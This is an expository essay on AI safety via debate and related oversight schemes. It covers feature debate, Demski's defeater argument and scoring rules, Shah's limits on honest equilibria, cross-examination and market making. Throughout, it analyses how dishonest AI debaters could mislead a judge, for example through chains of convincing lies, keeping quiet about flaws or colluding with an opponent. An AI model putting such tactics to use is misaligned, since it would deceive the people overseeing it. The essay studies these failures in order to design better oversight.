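- If a question has no useful way of splitting it, the debaters can't narrow down their disagreement. Where the judge stays at 50%, as with the evenly balanced switches, the reply regards this as acceptable, since the debate has taught the judge nothing but hasn't misled them either.
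- If the number of relevant facts is exponentially larger than the number of rounds, repeated halving doesn't reach a single fact in time.
- If the judge's bias affects which splits look valid or which leaf answers look true, challenges lead straight to the judge's mistake.

Kovařík accepted that the specific examples go away once debaters can challenge claims. He meant them to illustrate general problems, which he expects to arise in other protocols with different examples. In particular, there will probably always be a limit to how far a debater can take a given judge beyond what they already understand, and a true answer beyond that limit will lose. An honest debater would then want to say that the question is too difficult to explain, but the rules would have to stop dishonest debaters from using this excuse whenever they were losing.

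The counterexamples seem to show that even a judge who updates correctly needs debate rules that let the honest side get to the decisive fact. They don't show that debate fails on questions about lamps or rockets.

Kovařík and Carey themselves consider high-level claims essential. In their example, one debater says that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each debater is then committed to further facts, and one who is lying must eventually contradict an earlier claim or say something about a pixel that the judge can check. They don't yet have a model of these commitments. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts influence each other's probabilities, but they note that such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

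### Informants with opposed interests

Economists have studied a similar question for much longer. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a decision-maker who depends on information from people with a stake in the decision. Competition between these people can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know much about the subject or to think strategically, if their interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance their welfare. In other settings, competition works only if the decision-maker is also sceptical in a sophisticated way.

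Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the key condition for cases where the decision-maker can verify what the informants say. Whatever the true state of the world, at least one informant must want it known. That informant will reveal it, so all the information comes out.

Debate seems designed to meet this condition, since one debater gains whenever the other loses. However, debaters can reveal only a limited amount. Alice wants the judge to know that all twenty valves are sound, but she can reveal only ten. Kovařík and Carey reach much the same conclusion as Milgrom and Roberts for debates where the limit is high enough, and they too assume a naive judge.

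Scepticism can make up for some of the missing room. Bob needs to point out only one faulty valve to win, so if he describes the launch site instead, a sceptical judge would conclude that no valve is faulty. That inference depends on Bob having inspected the valves. If he hadn't, he wouldn't mention a faulty valve even if there were one.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can gain by choosing the rules with this in mind. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage rises have tended to help or harm productivity. Of 40 historical rises, 32 point one way and 8 the other. Two economists, each committed to one side, know all the cases, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can find four good ones, so a judge who simply weighs the evidence sees four examples on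 each side and learns nothing.

The politician can instead use a rule that rewards having more examples to choose from. One such rule is to announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The better-supported economist can put together 35,960 different sets, and the other only 70, so the highest-ranked set that either can submit belongs to the better-supported economist 99.8% of the time. Ranking all 65 million possible sets would be impractical, but a cruder rule can use the same idea. The politician could, for instance, prefer examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

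The rule tests which side has more arguments, so it will mislead a judge if the false side has many weak ones. It also requires the judge to commit to the rule in advance. Finding a perfect rule is hard in general, since Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NP.

Adding an informant can also leave the person receiving the information worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes how this can happen when revealing verifiable information has a cost and each informant reveals less when others reveal more. Adding an opponent could have the same effect in AI debate if gathering evidence is expensive for the debaters.

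### When the two sides' arguments cancel out

All these results rely on evidence the judge can verify. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models debaters who can also mislead. Two AI models debate whether an AI system's response contains an error. Each writes an initial analysis, and then they argue for opposite answers.

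The judge adds up log-likelihood ratios. For any piece of evidence, this is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence would be if one answer were true than if the other were. The total is

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B

where Λ₀ comes from the initial analyses and the judge's starting belief, and l_A and l_B are what the two debaters' messages add. Each debater has bounded persuasive power, so neither message can move the total by more than a fixed amount.

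Chen and colleagues prove that competitive debate between dishonest debaters gives an ideal judge the same error rate as no debate. Debate can't increase the error rate, because the judge can always ignore it. It can't reduce the error rate either, because two debaters with unlimited ability will each make the best possible case for their answer, whether or not it is true, so the judge learns nothing from their messages.

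The result depends mostly on the second half, which is closer to an assumption than a deduction. It is plausible if a dishonest debater can say anything an honest one can and the judge can't check any of it. But it isn't true of the prime-counting debate, where Alice eventually has to say that 91 is prime, or of feature debate, where nobody can reveal a faulty valve that doesn't exist. The result is best read as a warning about debates in which the judge can't check anything.

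Chen and colleagues show that debate can improve on no debate only if the messages contain information about the right answer beyond what was in the initial analyses. They give no general condition under which competitive debate beats no debate. They treat the extra information as enough for an improvement when the debaters collaborate, but it isn't quite enough. If a judge who is 90% sure moves to 85% after some debates and 95% after others, the messages were informative but never changed the verdict.

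Suppose a judge takes the debaters' messages at face value and starts out 80% sure of the wrong answer, so the odds of the right answer are 1 to 4. If each debater can multiply the odds by up to ten in their own favour, their effects cancel and the judge stays wrong. If the honest debater can multiply them by ten and the dishonest one only by two, the odds become 5 to 4 and the judge narrowly favours the right answer. If these factors were swapped, the debate would mislead many judges who started out right. For such a judge, debate beats no debate when it corrects more wrong verdicts than it creates. This requires a truth advantage, which means that debaters do better when they argue for the true answer than for a false one.

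If persuasive power depends on the debater's skill rather than on the truth, the judge will favour the more skilled debater. Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B debate the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with Llama also acting as judge. Working alone, each model had an F1 score of about 75 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. After competitive debates the score was about 60, which the researchers attribute to DeepSeek-R1's better debating skills. When they told the debaters to help each other find what they had missed, the score was 78. These models are old now, and the researchers instructed them to win but didn't train them to. Still, the drop after competitive debate is what the sum predicts when one side is more persuasive for reasons unrelated to truth.

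Newer experiments with code and logic tasks suggest when competition does help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Debate did better when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify.

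## A judge who errs but can be corrected: the argument from counterarguments

The original proof requires a judge who never makes a mistake, and the judge in feature debate always updates correctly, but real judges sometimes make mistakes and update incorrectly. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to justify debate for a judge who sometimes accepts bad arguments, as long as a counterargument can correct the judge. Such a counterargument is called a defeater, and the judge rejects the earlier argument after hearing it.

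### From bad outcomes to bad arguments

Demski starts from a hypothesis about human values. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) whether a world could be terrible by our own standards without anyone being able to explain to us why. Such a world might look good on the surface, even irresistible. It seems possible at first, because there is a limit to what anyone can describe to a person, and a tighter limit if the description must not change that person's values. A powerful AI could therefore build a world whose horrors were too complex to describe.

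Armstrong then adds an adviser to the story, a trustworthy AI that knows this world in detail and always speaks in a way that increases our understanding. The adviser only has to tell us which of our values the world violates, and roughly how we come to have that value. Armstrong thinks it could always do so, because our values come from us. If nobody could ever summarise the violation, it's hard to see in what sense the values were ours. He calls this case "almost definitionally impossible".

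A commenter objected that they know some art is bad but can't explain why in formal language. People often judge correctly without being able to give reasons, so the hypothesis is plausible but not obvious. Demski thinks it isn't clearly true or false.

If it is true, people could safely choose between an AI's proposals as long as they had a reliable source of defeaters to explain what was wrong with any terrible proposal. But Armstrong assumed that the adviser was trustworthy, and he is very sceptical that anyone can build one. Training an AI to argue against proposals wouldn't be enough, because it would learn to make clever objections to everything, including good proposals, and developers have no list of genuine defeaters to check its objections against.

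So Demski applies the same idea to the objections. He assumes that no argument is indescribably bad, meaning that every bad argument has a defeater. A bad defeater is also a bad argument, so it has a defeater too, and so on. If that's right, nobody has to trust the AI that raises the objections. A second AI can expose the bad ones, and developers only have to give it a reason to do so.

Demski defends this assumption by asking what it would even mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. This defence is weaker here than it was for values, because the soundness of an argument about turbulence doesn't depend on people, and the argument might fail for a reason no person could follow. It helps that by a dishonest argument Demski means a manipulative one, which looks valid to a person on first reading but is bad in some sense he leaves open. People seem more likely to be able to understand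 how a trick fooled them than to understand every possible error in physics.

Removing bad arguments also doesn't guarantee good outcomes, because people may ask the wrong question. Another commenter gives the example of people asking a system only how much a policy would improve some metric. The honest answer could be "a lot", even if the policy would be a disaster in other ways. The debaters would mention the disaster only if the rules rewarded them for challenging the question.

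### The judge who likes peaceful routes

When Rohin Shah asked Demski what sort of fallible judge he was imagining, Demski described a version of the travelling salesman problem. An AI proposes routes, and the judge can add up the distances but approves a route without checking whenever the AI uses a word like "peaceful" or "democratic". Demski admits that this is a little absurd, but says experiments have found similar effects. He also assumes that the judge corrects the error once someone explains it well enough.

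In complexity theory terms, this judge is a polynomial-time algorithm with failure states. It runs quickly and is usually right, but it returns the wrong result on some inputs.

For Irving and colleagues, each extra turn extends the range of questions that debate can settle, from NP after a single statement up to PSPACE. Demski's judge makes mistakes, and the later turns are used to correct them. He doesn't think a single statement gets this judge even as far as NP, because the AI would learn to make whichever statement was most convincing, and that might be a bad route described as "peaceful". If the later turns succeed, the judge ends up where a reliable judge would have been after the first statement. Demski says in the comments that error correction uses up the PSPACE capabilities of debate.

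Shah first suggested that a judge who was allowed to say "I don't know" could still reach NP in one step. That would help a judge who notices when they can't tell, but the judge in Demski's example feels quite sure about the route. After hearing the example, Shah accepted that one step wasn't enough.

Demski therefore limits his claim to questions like those in NP. He allows that the same game might also settle questions in PSPACE if training did reach an honest equilibrium, but he has no argument that it would.

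### Points for every turn

As in the kitten debate, a debater gains one point for a convincing defeater, and the other debater loses two. The judge gives each verdict assuming that nobody will defeat the new statement. A debater gains nothing for conceding or for making an unconvincing statement. The debate may stop at random after each turn, and it also ends when neither debater has more to say.

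Here is an invented debate with the judge who likes peaceful routes. The last two columns give the running totals.

| Turn | Statement | Judge's verdict | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: This peaceful route is 900 km long. | Approves it | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob: One leg is 250 km, not 50, so the route is 1,100 km long. | Rejects it | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice: A peaceful coast road saves those 200 km. | Approves it again | −1 | −1 |
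| 4 | Bob: There is no coast road on the map. | Rejects it again | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | Alice concedes. | | −3 | 0 |

If Alice had conceded on turn 3, she would have finished on −2 instead of −3, so her second lie lost her a point. It was still a gamble, because the debate might have stopped before Bob could reply.

Suppose the debate stops after any given turn with probability p, and that Bob exposes the lie if it continues. Alice gains one point immediately and loses two with probability 1 − p, so on average the lie earns her

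1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is negative whenever p is below one half. For example, if the debate has a 10% chance of stopping, a lie loses Alice 0.8 points on average. Conceding loses her nothing, so she should concede.

Now suppose that the penalty is only one point, which would make the game zero-sum. The lie then earns

1 − (1 − p) = p,

which is positive for every p above zero. A beaten debater should therefore always lie. With a 10% chance of stopping, each lie is worth only a tenth of a point, but Alice can keep going. If she answers every exposure with another lie, her gains and losses cancel until the debate stops. She comes out a point ahead if she had the last word, and level if Bob did. She has the last word with probability 1/(2 − p), or about 53%. Under Demski's penalty of two, the same persistence would cost her 4.2 points on average.

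When Bob always exposes the lie, any penalty above 1/(1 − p) makes lying unprofitable. With a 10% chance of stopping, 1.2 points would be enough. A two-point penalty leaves some margin for an opponent who makes mistakes.

How much margin depends on how often the opponent succeeds. If the debate continues and Bob defeats the lie with probability q, the lie earns

1 − 2q(1 − p).

With a 10% chance of stopping, lying loses Alice 0.44 points on average if Bob succeeds 80% of the time, but gains her 0.28 if he succeeds only 40% of the time. She breaks even when he succeeds about 56% of the time. As with the ten kinds of lie, a high average success rate isn't enough, because Alice will look for the lie that Bob is worst at defeating.

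Developers could increase the penalty. At a 40% success rate, a penalty of three points is just enough to make lying unprofitable. But honest debaters incur the same penalty whenever a dishonest defeater fools the judge, as happened to Bob on turn 3. He did nothing wrong and still finished with zero points, whereas he would have had one if Alice had honestly conceded. If this happens often, it will be rational for Bob to stop objecting.

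Because the points accumulate, Alice faces the same choice late in the debate as at the start. By turn 3 she has already lost two points and can't undo that, but another lie would still lose her as many points on average as it would in a new debate. When only the final verdict counts, a debater who is losing has nothing more to lose and may as well try anything.

A statement's score also depends only on how the judge reacts to it and to the next statement. Demski sees this as an advantage, because developers can reward each statement on its own. They don't have to train the AI to plan many moves ahead and manoeuvre into a good position, which they don't want an honest debater to do anyway.

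The rule doesn't reward an opening answer, however good it is. The first AI still has a reason to open well, because its opponent can defeat a mediocre answer by offering a better one, as the second AI did with the donuts. If the opening answer is already the best available, an honest opponent should concede immediately.

When both debaters are honest, then, nearly every debate ends after one answer. That would save the judge a lot of time, but during training the debaters would get hardly any practice at defeating dishonest objections, which is the skill that keeps everyone honest. A quick concession is also hard to interpret, because a debater might concede after finding no flaw, or after finding one and judging it too risky to mention.

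### Should one debater's loss be the other's gain?

Each successful defeater in Demski's game gives one debater a point and takes two from the other, so their combined score falls by one. In the kitten debate, both AIs finished on −1. If the second AI had kept quiet about the kitten, both would have finished on zero.

Vojtěch Kovařík, one of the two researchers behind feature debate, had already warned against this kind of incentive. In an example that Demski quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to say nothing if it means that both sides lose, in which case the judge never learns of the flaw.

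Demski agrees that developers shouldn't penalise both sides for confusing the judge, and his rule doesn't do this. But Kovařík argues more broadly that once the debaters' interests aren't completely opposed, they have to weigh exposing each other's flaws against keeping their combined reward high. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people. Two such people playing Demski's game would quickly agree never to object to anything.

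Demski thinks that this worry treats the training process too much like a person. He compares his game to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither betrayed. Two clever people might find a way to cooperate, but an AI trained only on the immediate result of its own move learns to betray, because betrayal gives it a better result every time. In the same way, Bob gets a point for defeating Alice's route and nothing for sparing her.

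This is a good reply as long as developers do reward each statement separately. It doesn't cover an AI that has developed its own goals during training and cooperates with its opponent to pursue them. Demski accepts that this could happen, and leaves that problem to more general safety methods.

Demski also sees a possible benefit in giving up zero-sum scoring. In an ordinary debate, one side usually has to defend a worse answer. Suppose developers had a tool that could look inside an AI and detect when it was planning to deceive the judge. If they used it to punish lying in an ordinary debate, the side with the worse answer might have nothing to say, and training could stall. In his game both sides are supposed to be honest, so developers could punish every lie. But they would lose this benefit if they required the second debater to offer an alternative, because that debater would have to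 lie whenever the first answer was very good.

After a long exchange with Shah, Demski added a note to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* conceding that he hadn't given much of an argument for his scoring rule. Its two-point penalty is meant to stop a beaten debater from arguing forever, but the debater can only do that with a new convincing lie every time. If the lies run out, the honest side eventually gets the last word and wins under zero-sum scoring too. If they never run out, honest arguments must also have convincing dishonest defeaters, and Shah argued that no scoring rule could then guarantee honesty.

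Demski concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his rule to be useful. He still prefers to assume only that lies become harder to find during training, not that they run out. But then a debater should sometimes fail to find a convincing lie in time, whatever the penalty. Kovařík seems to be right about the scoring, since zero-sum scoring doesn't tempt debaters to keep quiet and Demski no longer has a strong reason to give it up. The assumption that bad arguments have defeaters doesn't depend on which of them is right.

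### Describing a flaw and recognising it

A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* pointed out that this assumption combines two conditions. First, somebody must be able to describe the flaw to the judge in a suitably simple form. Second, the judge must see that the description applies to the argument. Armstrong's hypothesis supports only the first condition, and the commenter saw no reason to think that the second holds in general.

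The well-known false proof that 1 equals 2 shows the difference. It starts from a = b and, a few lines later, divides both sides of an equation by a − b. Bob can describe the flaw in five words: "This step divides by zero." A judge who knows some algebra looks back at the first line, sees that a − b must be zero, and rejects the proof.

A judge who has never studied algebra hears the same five words from Bob. Alice replies that a − b is a number like any other, and the judge can't tell who is right. Bob's description of the flaw is correct, but it doesn't help this judge, because Bob could have made the same accusation just as easily against a sound proof. The honest side has an advantage only if the judge can tell which accusations are true.

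The explanation may also require far more background than the argument it answers. Another commenter gives the example of the claim that you can't explain where the universe comes from without God. The commenter thinks this claim is mistaken, but that seeing why requires a formal idea of simplicity, under which an explanation that sounds simple can be very complex. That idea is hard to teach to a stranger on the street. In practice, the commenter says, both sides exchange short remarks that sound true, and the listener learns little.

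The same commenter imagines a person who has read some popular books on quantum mechanics and has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. The person can consult two superintelligent AIs, one trying to raise their score and the other trying to lower it, but doesn't know which is which. The commenter expects the person to do badly, because a few well-chosen half-truths are enough to ruin a shaky understanding. This prediction is a guess, and the person's task is harder than judging a debate, since they have to understand a whole subject while a judge has to settle only the point in dispute. But the worry clearly applies when the point in dispute can't be understood without the subject.

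Length can be a problem even if the judge would understand every explanation. A third commenter describes a debate in which one side speaks for 10 minutes, the other needs 20 minutes to explain what was wrong with that, and the reply takes 40. If the speeches kept doubling, the tenth would last 85 hours, even though every argument has a defeater, as Demski assumes.

Demski doesn't require the judge to be correct after every turn. The judge may be wrong after turn 1 and again after turn 3, but must correct the error after turns 2 and 4, when Bob gives a valid explanation.

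The formula for lying gives a rough idea of how reliably this has to happen. Bob's success rate q depends on both whether he finds the flaw and whether the judge accepts his explanation. If Bob always finds the flaw but the judge accepts only half of his valid explanations, q is one half and a lie earns 1 − (1 − p) = p. That is what it earned when the penalty was too small, so lying is worthwhile again. With a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, the judge has to accept more than 56% of valid explanations even if Bob never misses a flaw. If Bob finds only 70% of the flaws, the judge has to accept about 79%.

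### Plato's lunch again

Some true answers won't win even if the judge accepts every valid explanation. Shah originally argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied weak factored cognition. Demski offered Plato's lunch as a counterexample.

If Alice correctly says "fish", Bob can point out that she has no evidence, and the judge is right to give him the point. This is consistent with Demski's assumption, because no bad argument went undefeated. The true answer lost because Alice had no argument for it. Shah eventually agreed that the assumption doesn't imply weak factored cognition.

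If Demski's assumptions hold, debate therefore has a kind of soundness without completeness. An honest defender may lose because the evidence is gone, as with the fish, or because the supporting argument is too large for the judge to check, as with the sum of a million numbers. Demski says he aims more to avoid mistakes than to get the best answer the available information allows.

That is very useful to a supervisor who mainly fears being misled by an AI, but much less useful to one who needs to know the answer. It also limits what the judge can learn from a defeat. When "fish" loses, the judge should conclude only that Alice hasn't supported her answer, not that Plato ate something else, because Alice could have defeated Bob in the same way if he had claimed that it was bread.

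## What happens when every argument has a convincing reply

Demski assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, but this doesn't rule out defeaters for good arguments. A dishonest defeater might persuade the judge to reject a true claim, and the honest side's reply might have a dishonest defeater too. If this can go on forever, truth can lose even if the judge accepts every valid correction. This is the hardest case for anyone who hopes truth can win even though the judge is often wrong along the way.

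### The last word

Suppose the judge gives one verdict at the end of the debate. The winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both sides 0. If every statement has a convincing reply, the judge always agrees with whoever has just spoken. In a debate of exactly ten turns, the second speaker speaks last and so wins every time, whatever the question. If the debate stops at random, each side wins about half the time.

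When every argument has a convincing reply, a debater scores no better by being honest than by lying. If both debaters name the true answer at the start, they draw and score zero. If Bob names a false answer instead, they argue until the debate stops, and his average score is still about zero. He therefore has no incentive to prefer one answer over the other. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski accepted that honesty is an equilibrium here, but a very weak one.

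Bob is more tempted to lie when the debaters take turns and Alice opens with the true answer. He can concede and lose for certain, or lie and win almost half the time. Rohin Shah had argued that an honest debater never runs out of moves, because every dishonest argument has an honest defeater. Demski pointed out that this helps only against a liar, since Bob has no honest reply to an honest opponent. Shah answered that developers could still use the first debater's opening statement. But if replies never run out, a false opening wins as often as a true one, so Alice has no particular reason to be honest either.

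Small imperfections make this worse. Demski describes a debater who lies only when the alternative is to concede. Against a perfect opponent, this debater does no worse by lying than by conceding. But if the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, and the honest side misses one reply in twenty while the liar never misses, the honest side wins only about 40% of debates.

### Why a better scoring rule wouldn't help

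Shah argued that no scoring rule can fix this. His argument has four premises:

1. Every statement, honest or dishonest, has a reply that convinces the judge to reject it.
2. The debaters can find these replies.
3. Rewards depend only on the judge's verdicts.
4. Within the game, the only thing that sets honest statements apart is that some of them have no convincing reply.

If every statement has a convincing reply, that one difference disappears. Then for any honest strategy, another strategy that lies at least some of the time earns just as much. So no scoring rule based on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium.

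When every argument has a convincing reply, honesty may still be one equilibrium among several, but the rewards don't steer training towards it. Shah expects that either the first debater says something and the second concedes, or both keep replying until the debate stops. Under Demski's own rule, a liar could open and an honest opponent might stay silent for fear of losing points to the next lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

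The premise that every statement has a convincing reply is false for some questions. If a judge has a calculator, no reply will persuade them that 7 times 13 isn't 91. The premise is more plausible for questions such as whether a policy is wise. Demski adopts it as a cautious assumption because, for any belief a person holds, there may be some possible text that would talk them out of it, and he has no strong reason to think that people are immune.

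Developers could also base debaters' rewards on something other than the judge's verdicts. Shah allows for this, but it requires another way to tell good arguments from bad ones. If developers had a reliable way to do that, they would have much less need for debate.

The fourth premise seems the most doubtful, because replies can be convincing to different degrees. Suppose an honest reply convinces the judge 90% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. Every statement then has a reply that usually works, but the honest side still wins about two-thirds of the time in a long debate that stops at random. Shah presents his argument as a worst case, and it seems right for that case. But debate fails this badly only if dishonest replies are as convincing as honest ones, which doesn't follow from every statement having a convincing reply.

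The remaining premise, that debaters can find the replies, is the one Demski eventually gave up.

### When the replies run out

Shah also said that honesty would win if every chain of convincing replies ended within the length of the debate. Demski had assumed that every dishonest statement has an honest defeater, so a chain can end only with an honest statement, which gives the honest side the last word. Demski agreed that there would be no dishonest equilibrium under this condition.

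A chain of replies can end, as in a debate about whether any bus reaches the station before 7 on a Sunday. Alice correctly says that one arrives at 6.40. Bob replies that the small "a" beside this bus in the timetable means it doesn't run on Sundays. The judge sees the "a" and believes him. Alice then points to the key at the bottom of the page, where "a" means "not on public holidays". The judge reads the key, and Bob has no reply. Alice wins any debate of three turns or more, but Bob would win one limited to two turns because the judge would still wrongly believe him.

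Now suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a new bus route would cover its costs, and in fact it would. Alice says a similar route in the next town covers its costs. Bob replies that students from the college there fill the buses. Alice cites a survey which found that most passengers were commuters, and Bob says the survey took place in August, when the students were away. Alice says ticket sales in October showed the same pattern, and Bob says the railway was closed that month.

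Bob is inventing his objections, but they sound as good as Alice's, and the judge can't look anything up. After six turns the judge agrees with Bob. A seventh would bring the judge back to Alice, and an eighth would help Bob again.

A finite chain can still be too long for the debate. If Alice needs eleven turns to reach a document the judge can check, she loses a ten-turn debate. Shah also considers a mixed case in which most chains end quickly but a few don't. Honesty is then usually the better strategy, but on some questions debaters can lie without losing anything. Developers wouldn't know in advance which questions those are.

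### Arguments that never reach a leaf

Splitting claims into sub-claims doesn't automatically solve the problem. When Beth Barnes referred Demski to her team's newer debate rules, he objected that the team's analysis showed only that debaters would choose answers that no rival answer could beat after D steps of debate. Demski argued that an answer could pass this test for every D and still be dishonest, because its argument tree might never reach a leaf. His earlier argument for 2 + 2 = 5 never reaches one because it keeps appealing to larger sums.

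Barnes replied that this is a concern only if no answer has a tree that reaches its leaves within D steps. An answer with such a tree beats any answer that depends on a deeper one. This is essentially Shah's condition applied to trees.

Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version, called looping, in *Debate update*. When a random draw decides who chooses the next point to examine, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they win the draw. The debate may then never reach anything the judge can understand. The small penalty for choosing the next point is meant to prevent this. After each round, both debaters say whether they will accept the penalty. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, a random draw decides who chooses.

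Bob now loses something every round he keeps the argument going. If he stops, the judge is left with two conflicting answers and no reason to trust his. He may be able to force a draw, but he can't win just by speaking last. This depends on the judge refusing to believe a disputed claim merely because it is the latest one. The judge in the bus route debate believed the latest claim for that reason.

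Barnes also suggested a remedy based on cross-examination, in which each debater commits to a whole argument tree and the other points to its weakest step or to a branch that never ends. Against 2 + 2 = 5, the honest debater could ask the opponent's saved copy where the chain of appeals stops. If the answer is 2 + 1,000 = 1,003, the judge can check it. If the copy can't name a stopping point, the argument has no support. Demski noted that without this commitment, the dishonest debater could dodge the question or claim that the tree is very large.

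However, Barnes accepts that this works for very large trees only if debaters have unlimited computing power to find the weakest step. She thinks debate between realistic debaters probably can't supervise anything beyond NP. Barnes and Christiano put the limit at MA, a class like NP in which the checker may also use random numbers, and call their earlier hopes "overly optimistic". This concession brings debate down from PSPACE to roughly the level that Demski was aiming for with a fallible judge.

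### Lies that exist but are hard to find

Demski didn't want to assume that a dishonest debater eventually runs out of convincing replies. His weaker assumption was that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a dishonest defeater for any claim, but that finding one may be much harder than finding an honest defeater.

This can support a claim about training, but not one about equilibrium. In equilibrium, debaters already know every lie that works and know that their opponents do too, while debaters in training don't. That difference can matter a lot. The table gives the honest side's chance of winning if it always finds a reply and the liar sometimes doesn't, assuming that the judge sides with the last speaker and each debater is equally likely to speak first.

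| How often the liar finds a reply | 10% chance of stopping after each turn | 1% chance of stopping after each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 99% | 52% | 67% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

When the liar has trouble finding convincing lies, longer debates give the honest side a large advantage. But the advantage shrinks as the liar improves, and against a perfect liar it disappears however long the debate is. Training is supposed to make debaters better at finding convincing replies, so an advantage seen early in training may not last.

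Demski's best argument for honesty is that training changes a model in small steps, so to abandon honesty successfully, a debater would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step". Clumsy lies would lose, and training would discourage them before they became good. This is plausible for elaborate lies but less so for slight exaggerations, which might help a debater win from the start if opponents rarely challenge them, and which it could gradually build on.

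Working this out made Demski somewhat less confident in debate. He conceded that he had been talking about an honest equilibrium without noticing that it requires that there be no convincing lies. He thinks the same is true of ordinary debate. He also expects it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions about training.

Shah conceded that his argument for honesty works only if chains of replies end, and that otherwise honesty is only one of several equilibria. He agreed that a difference in difficulty could be a reason to expect honest debaters in practice. But he still thought that some good arguments must have no defeater, unless the AI has another source of information about which arguments are good. Demski wasn't confident enough to assume that.

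### Building up honesty one level at a time

Demski defines a-honesty and b-honesty to try to describe what training could achieve first. An a-honest statement only has to survive a single reply, while a b-honest one has to survive many. Both definitions are recursive, because the replies must be honest in the same sense, so they have to be applied backwards from the end of a chain of replies. In the timetable debate, Alice's remark about the key has no convincing reply, so it is a-honest. Bob's remark about Sundays is not a-honest, because Alice's a-honest reply defeats it. Alice's opening statement is therefore a-honest, even though Bob briefly convinced the judge that it was false.

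The bus route debate has no last statement to start from, so the definition holds whether Alice's statements are all a-honest and Bob's are not, or the reverse. When the replies never end, even the definition doesn't determine which debater is lying, much as Shah argued.

Demski expects a-honesty to be easier to train because it can spread from the start of the debate. Honest objections to false opening statements should be fairly common, so debaters learn to open honestly. Next they learn to reply honestly, then to answer those replies honestly. Training can't establish b-honesty in this order, because an opening statement is b-honest only if the rest of the debate probably is too. If it isn't, debaters may just learn to push their contradictions further down the tree.

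Demski's plan to let the judge consult earlier generations of debaters would also keep chains of replies short, because a dispute that once took several might take only one. He calls the resulting standard a\*-honesty, which is a-honesty before a better-equipped judge.

Paul Christiano suggested a similar countdown when Demski (2020) asked *How should AI debate be judged?* If no time is left, the judge gives a best guess. If time is left and nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended every statement in a debate one step shorter. The countdown guarantees that every debate ends, but not that it ends with a statement the judge can check. In the bus route case, the judge would still have to guess.

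### Predicting where the judge will end up

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a way to make it matter less who argues last. One AI model, the predictor, estimates how likely the judge is to answer yes once the arguments are over. Another, the arguer, produces an argument that shifts this estimate as much as possible. The predictor then makes a new estimate, and the two repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. The judge reads the arguments and answers, and developers use that answer to train the predictor. After training, they keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

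The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a market puts the chance of "yes" at 60%, so a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs 60 cents. A trader with an argument that would raise the chance to 90% can buy "yes" shares before making it and earn an average profit of 50%. A trader who can lower the chance to 30% can buy "no" shares at 40 cents and earn 75%. If the price is stable, presumably nobody has an argument left that would move it.

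In the timetable debate, a good predictor would predict that the judge eventually reads the key. Bob's remark about Sundays wouldn't change the prediction, so the arguer would get no reward for making it. But the bus route debate has no final belief to predict. The predictor can keep changing its estimate or settle on 50%, from which developers would learn nothing about the route.

In market making, the predictor's target is the belief that no further argument would change, so whether a stable prediction is correct depends entirely on how the judge updates. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can win while the judge still wrongly believes that there are 26 primes up to 100. With the same judge, the predictor in market making would learn to answer 26, and that prediction would be stable because no argument would change the judge's belief.

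Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones, and hopes that cross-examination will help. He still expects market making to do at least as well as debate, because it covers all potentially convincing arguments rather than only those for the two most convincing answers. The wider range would help a judge who needs a neglected true argument, but it would also expose a gullible judge to more false ones. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which recommends market making for language models, contrasts it with "a contest of persuasion or subjective judgment". That contrast seems too generous to market making, since the predictor is predicting a subjective judgement that the judge reaches through persuasion.

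Market making also loses much of debate's efficiency. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* considers a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Adding a million numbers takes about 20 steps in debate but around a million in market making, because the judge has no reason to believe the arguer's claim about the total of half the list. Hubinger later let the arguer consult the predictor on other questions, so an argument could cite the predictor's totals for the two halves. But then the judge is again trusting answers they can't check, and arguments can be circular. The predictor's wrong answer that 8 − 5 = 2 might rest on its wrong answer that 2 + 5 = 8, which might in turn rest on the first.

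True claims can lose in this kind of market even if the chain of replies ends. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to decisions in general. Copies of a model take turns giving the judge information. At the end, the judge uses everything they have heard to assess how much each contribution improved the decision, and rewards it by that amount minus the cost of providing it. In equilibrium, the first copy says something that the others can't profitably undermine, so they stay silent.

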